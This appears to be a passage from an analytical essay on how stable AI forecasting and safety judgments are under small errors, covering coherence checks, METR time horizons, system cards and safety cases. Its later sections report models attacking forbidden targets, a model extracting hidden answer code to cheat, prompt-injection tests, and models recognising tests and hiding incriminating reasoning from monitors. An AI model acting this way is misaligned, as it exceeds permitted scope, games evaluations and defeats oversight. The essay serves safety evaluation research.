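How much these sensitivities matter depends on how large the errors are. One way to look for errors is to test whether a language model's probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. No one has to wait for the events to happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten such checks, one of which tests the arithmetic behind Carlsmith's estimate:

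P(A) · P(B if A) · P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C).

A violation counted as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this three-stage check in 30% of cases built from questions on forecasting sites and 54% of cases built from news articles. It failed the simpler check on an event and its opposite in 58% of the forecasting-site cases and 52% of the news cases.

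These models are now old, but incoherence has not disappeared. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and 1,587 forecasting questions that a benchmark released between May and July 2026, and also asked it about related events. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses). For lists of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the totals were off by about 47 points.

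These gaps set a minimum for the errors, because the true probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. If a model's two figures miss that total by 22 points, at least one of them is wrong by 11 points or more.

Some of the incoherence is random variation, but probably not most of it. For forecasts that should sum to 100%, averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 reduced the violations by only about 42%. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts using GPT-5.1's written reasoning. This cut the squared errors for opposites and for lists by about 90%, leaving errors of around 7 and 15 points respectively.

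Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. They found that correcting a model's answers to satisfy one check didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent set, which removed every violation they measured but improved accuracy by less than 3%. Their trained model improved it by 9%. Coherence checks can therefore reveal errors, but passing them doesn't put an upper limit on ε.

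A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Yuan and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on whether GPT-5.1 is calibrated. They tried Platt scaling, a standard correction for probabilities that are consistently too extreme or too cautious, and it made the model's forecasts slightly less accurate. This suggests that the model's errors aren't mainly due to a consistent bias of this kind.

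The ε in the definition of stability measures errors against true yes-or-no answers, so accuracy against real outcomes is a closer match to it. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its root-mean-square error was therefore about 39 percentage points. Much of this error must come from uncertainty about the future that no forecaster could remove, so it would probably be lower for subclaims about existing facts, such as whether a study used a control group.

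But even the 11-point minimum would be too large for a deep debate. With a ρ of 4 and an ε of 11%, the conclusion can be wrong up to 44% of the time after one level, and the bound exceeds 100% after two.

### Graded probabilities and ρ

The two approaches connect if we write a yes-or-no argument as a probabilistic model in which each subclaim has a probability and errors are independent. The slope for a subclaim is the rate at which the conclusion's probability changes with that subclaim's probability. At the true answers, where every probability is 0 or 1, this slope is 1 or −1 if reversing the subclaim alone reverses the conclusion, and 0 otherwise. The absolute values of the slopes add up to the *sensitivity* from query complexity.

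If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims and all ten are true, the sum of the slopes is ten, the same as the fractional block sensitivity ρ. If a claim needs a majority of its 99 subclaims and 66 are true, the sum is 0 but ρ is 3.88. The sum is lower because slopes don't capture errors that matter only in groups, while ρ does.

Chan and Darwiche's distance fails in the opposite direction. If a subclaim is assigned probability 1, any doubt about it changes its log-odds by an infinite amount. The distance is then infinite and gives no useful bound, even for an argument with a ρ of 1.98. The distance is also infinite when Carlsmith's last premise moves from 95% to 100%, although the estimate rises only from 5.1% to 5.4%. This is because the distance bounds the change in every query, including the probability that humanity's loss of power would not be a catastrophe, which falls from 5% to zero.

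The value of ρ for Carlsmith's argument depends on which premises are true. If all six are true, ρ is 6, and a 10% chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong up to 60% of the time. If at least one is false, ρ is 1. His probability estimate expresses uncertainty about which case holds, so its sensitivity to small changes can't replace ρ.

A debate about the estimate itself would need a yes-or-no question, such as "Do these premises imply a risk of at least 5%?", and its stability would depend on the threshold. With a 5% threshold, lowering either 40% premise by just over one percentage point changes the answer to no. If the threshold is 1%, the answer is still yes after all six premises are lowered by ten percentage points.

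## Safety judgments about AI systems

Carlsmith's estimate is about AI in general, but developers and outside evaluators have to judge particular models. They ask, for example, whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks and, if so, whether it would stay within its instructions. The form of the judgment largely determines how stable their argument can be.

| Form | Example | What would reverse it | ρ |
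|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong in any case | No prompt gets the model to help with an attack | One counterexample | The number of cases |
| A quantity is below a threshold | The model can't yet automate AI research | An error larger than the margin | High if the margin is narrow |
| Most tests agree | The model usually respects limits | Many wrong results, perhaps from one shared fault | Low if nearly all agree |

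### Claims that cover every case

The claim "No prompt makes this model help with a cyberattack" is a conjunction with one subclaim for every possible prompt. If the claim is true, its ρ is the number of possible prompts, and no test can cover them all.

Developers can at least measure how quickly such a claim fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test that the model passes only if an automated attacker fails in all n attempts to obtain harmful help. In another test, the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. At least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If attacks were independent, an attacker would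 have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, and one who learns from failures might need fewer.

A developer can sometimes replace the universal claim with one that has a margin. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Suppose an attacker makes 100 requests and needs 20 useful answers. If the model refuses all 100, the claim that no useful answer gets through has a ρ of 100, but the claim that fewer than 20 get through has a ρ of 5. The error rate ε has to include the chance that the attacker finds a *universal jailbreak*, a way of asking that gets the model to answer almost any request, because all the refusals would fail together. The replacement is less useful where one answer might be enough to cause the harm, such as a working exploit for a common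 program.

Claims about a model's conduct can be universal too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that combines extremely hard hacking tasks with an easier target the model has no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

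The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A single such run refutes the claim that Astra always stays within its permitted scope, provided that Astra's behaviour in the simulation is a fair guide to what it would really do.

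### An unstable estimate and a steadier verdict

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a common basis for threshold judgments. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

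| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. A single scoring decision can change the result by a factor of 24 or more. Yet METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that it did not reach OpenAI's highest risk level for self-improvement.

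The verdict is more stable than the estimate because METR based it on other evidence. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. But OpenAI supplied the scores for its own model, and a trend poorly predicts the capabilities of a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

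METR could still use the time horizon in an earlier verdict, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but if even 350 minutes is far below the dangerous level, the verdict holds wherever in the range the true value lies.

A time horizon also depends on choices other than how cheating is scored. In March, METR (2026) examined several of them, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

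| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in the tasks' human times | about 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

The second row is odd because it assumes better results than the model achieved, yet the horizon is shorter. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, so without them it is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

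Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) had reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 times are estimates, and if these are mostly too high, the strongest models' horizons will be too high as well.

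How much this matters depends on the threshold. Using a different one of the four values in the table can change the conclusion about whether Opus 4.6 has a horizon of at least ten hours, but not about whether it has one of at least 40 hours.

### What "cannot rule out" changes

Developers can also decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release if a model has a High level of a dangerous capability, and during development as well if the level is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

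On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it had already begun to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level.

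The August rule reverses the burden of proof, since a model counts as Critical until the evidence shows that it isn't. Suppose, to simplify, that the Critical level begins at a true score of 80 on some test, and measured scores have a standard error of 5 points. A developer who goes by the best estimate takes precautions when the measured score is at least 80, and so misses half the models whose true score is exactly 80. A developer who demands 95% confidence that the model is below 80 takes precautions when the measured score is at least about 72. This developer misses only 5% of the models at 80, but also takes precautions with about 36% of those whose true score is 70.

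A small error near 72 can still change the conclusion, but the mistake is more likely to mean unnecessary precautions than a dangerous model without them. The rule also gives the developer a reason to test well. Halving the standard error would move the trigger from 72 to 76 and reduce the number of false alarms. Poor tests would cause more false alarms, so the developer can't avoid precautions by testing poorly, just as the maker of a generic drug can't pass an equivalence test by running a small trial.

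With Astra, the rule made the decision more stable than the classification was. The label changed from "possibly Critical" to "Critical" in under four weeks, but the company had already started strengthening its safeguards at the first announcement.

The evidence for the final classification was mixed. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But OpenAI suspected this score was inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and then broke in through another that it remembered. The company therefore built a test from newer flaws, on which Astra also did far better than Sol. In trials under expert supervision, Astra broke out of a hardened browser after 29 hours, though that version lacked some of the usual protections. Breaking out of the official release took another 12 hours. Astra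 also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

By contrast, the security company Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. A working break-in still shows that Astra can attack that target, however many attempts fail elsewhere. But the first condition for the Critical level requires *many* hardened systems, and the company describes only the browser and the operating system in any detail, so it is a judgment to go from those two to "many".

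### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI follows the same precautionary principle when it scores individual questions. Astra refuses many questions about biology, which hides how many it could answer. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold for the High level is the expert baseline of 80%. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%. OpenAI then counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, which added 16 questions and raised the score to 90%. Astra would have needed to answer ten of those 16 correctly to reach 80%.

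This test is therefore inconclusive by itself. Astra exceeded the threshold on two of the other three tests for the High level and fell short on the third, with or without the adjustment. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology.

For the Critical level in biology, Astra fell below all four thresholds. If crossing any one of them would have been enough to reach that level, the conclusion that Astra is below it needs all four results to be right, so its ρ is 4. The closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The results could also share a fault, because OpenAI based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary and describes those three as difficult to set.

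### Models that recognise tests

Judgments about how a model behaves usually rest on many test scenarios. If a model behaves well in all of 99 scenarios, the claim that it behaves well in most of them has a ρ of 1.98. But all 99 results could be misleading in the same way if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in tests, and this fault threatens more safety tests at once than any other.

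Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest effort. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at high effort. Given these rates and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about its alignment. Anthropic reports that such statements are also significantly more common from its Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models.

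A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro is from 2025, so current models may do better.

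When a model recognises some safety tests as tests, how much this weakens the evidence depends on which ones it recognises. If 1,000 independent runs contain no misbehaviour, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. If the model recognised a random half of the tests, and the other half are still informative, that limit rises only to 0.6%. But recognition is unlikely to be random. The scenarios that matter most, those that offer an obvious opportunity for serious misbehaviour, may also be the easiest to recognise.

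One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past sessions and had Astra and Sol each continue them with simulated tools. A monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the difference does not depend on runs where a model expressed that awareness, though unexpressed awareness could still affect it.

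If the monitor missed 39 serious cases by Astra, Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour would equal Sol's. That is 0.07% of the tasks, so the claim that Astra misbehaved less often has a ρ of about 1,400. Random errors would mostly affect both models and are unlikely to reverse the result. A more worrying possibility is that the monitor works less well on Astra. It judges misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor were less than 47% as likely to catch a serious case by Astra as one by Sol, Astra's true rate would be higher than Sol's.

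A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's hacking tasks, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about what it would do in real systems. The institute was still investigating this. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test can't tell whether the result overstates or understates the danger.

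### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. Because a safety case breaks one claim into subclaims, it matters whether the conclusion survives small errors in them.

Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketch one that relies on debate itself in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate, and the argument for its safety has four main claims:

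1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

All four claims must hold, so ρ is 4, and a 5% doubt about each guarantees only 80% confidence that all of them are true. The fourth claim adds a margin for error by making occasional dishonesty acceptable. The second claim depends on the theory of debate, and so on whether the training questions have stable arguments. If too many don't, an agent could do well in the debate game without being honest.

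Engineers often try to strengthen a safety case with a second, different argument for the same claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied such *multi-legged* arguments with a probabilistic model of a simple safety system, in which one leg relied on testing and the other on formal verification. In a plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they found cases in which adding a second leg that entirely supported the claim reduced confidence in it.

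A good result can lower confidence if it casts doubt on the method that produced it. Suppose 85% of models are ordinary, 10% are flawless and 5% are skilled at hiding misbehaviour. An ordinary model has a 90% chance of showing some minor misconduct in tests, and the others show none. A clean test record then raises the probability that a model is hiding misbehaviour from 5% to 21%, because it rules out most ordinary models. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and that OpenAI had found and reported them. METR could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

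In any debate about safety, a rule that counts each clean test as evidence that the model is safe can give the wrong answer, and the stability check would not reveal the error.

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed methods for calculating a level of confidence in a whole safety case. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system. Supporters had usually illustrated each method with an example that gave a plausible answer, instead of testing it in an experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples in which the methods gave implausible answers.

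Barrett and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They worked through an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence in the argument, but trying to do so revealed ways to improve it. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they proposed a panel of language models that follows the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. The panel's estimates would be more consistent, but its members would make many of the same mistakes.

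The bound ρ·ε has the same difficulty, because using it requires a value for ε, and nobody has a reliable one for a subclaim such as "the model did not recognise this test".

### Close calls and wide margins

We should expect many close calls about capability, because developers test each new model against the next dangerous level, and as models improve, one will eventually land near it. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. If that rate continued, a model with half the dangerous time horizon would have successors at the threshold within four months. In the same post, one of the main researchers behind the measurements warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

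But only some models are close to any given threshold. Codex-Max was an unremarkable step on a known trend, and Astra was well short of most of the Critical thresholds in biology. Developers can also add margin by acting early, as OpenAI did in August. Acting early causes delay and restricts access, which gives a company that sets its own thresholds a reason to choose narrow margins.

Margins are more promising for judgments about a model's capability than for judgments about its conduct. A developer who is unsure how capable a model is can assume that it is dangerous and protect it accordingly. The developer can also assume that the model will misbehave, but must then show that the safeguards would stop it, which is another claim about many cases. A wider margin also does little to improve judgments about conduct when a model can recognize tests, because a model that behaves well only in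 tests can get a perfect score.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's assessment that the model's overall alignment risk was "very low", unchanged from its assessments of the two previous models. Yet Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of tests more often than those models did. A verdict can stay the same because the evidence leaves plenty of margin, or because a less safe model would have produced much the same evidence.

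These cases are a handful of prominent examples, so they don't show how often safety judgments are close. METR's comparison of modelling choices is systematic, but it covers one measurement and not the verdicts that evaluators base on it. A broader study could take every threshold judgment from a year of system cards, repeat each with all the scoring methods that experts consider reasonable, and count how many change. For example, the treatment of refusals changes the result of one of Astra's four tests for the High level in biology. Rescoring would not detect a model that had recognised the tests. To detect that, evaluators would need to compare its behaviour in tests and in real use.
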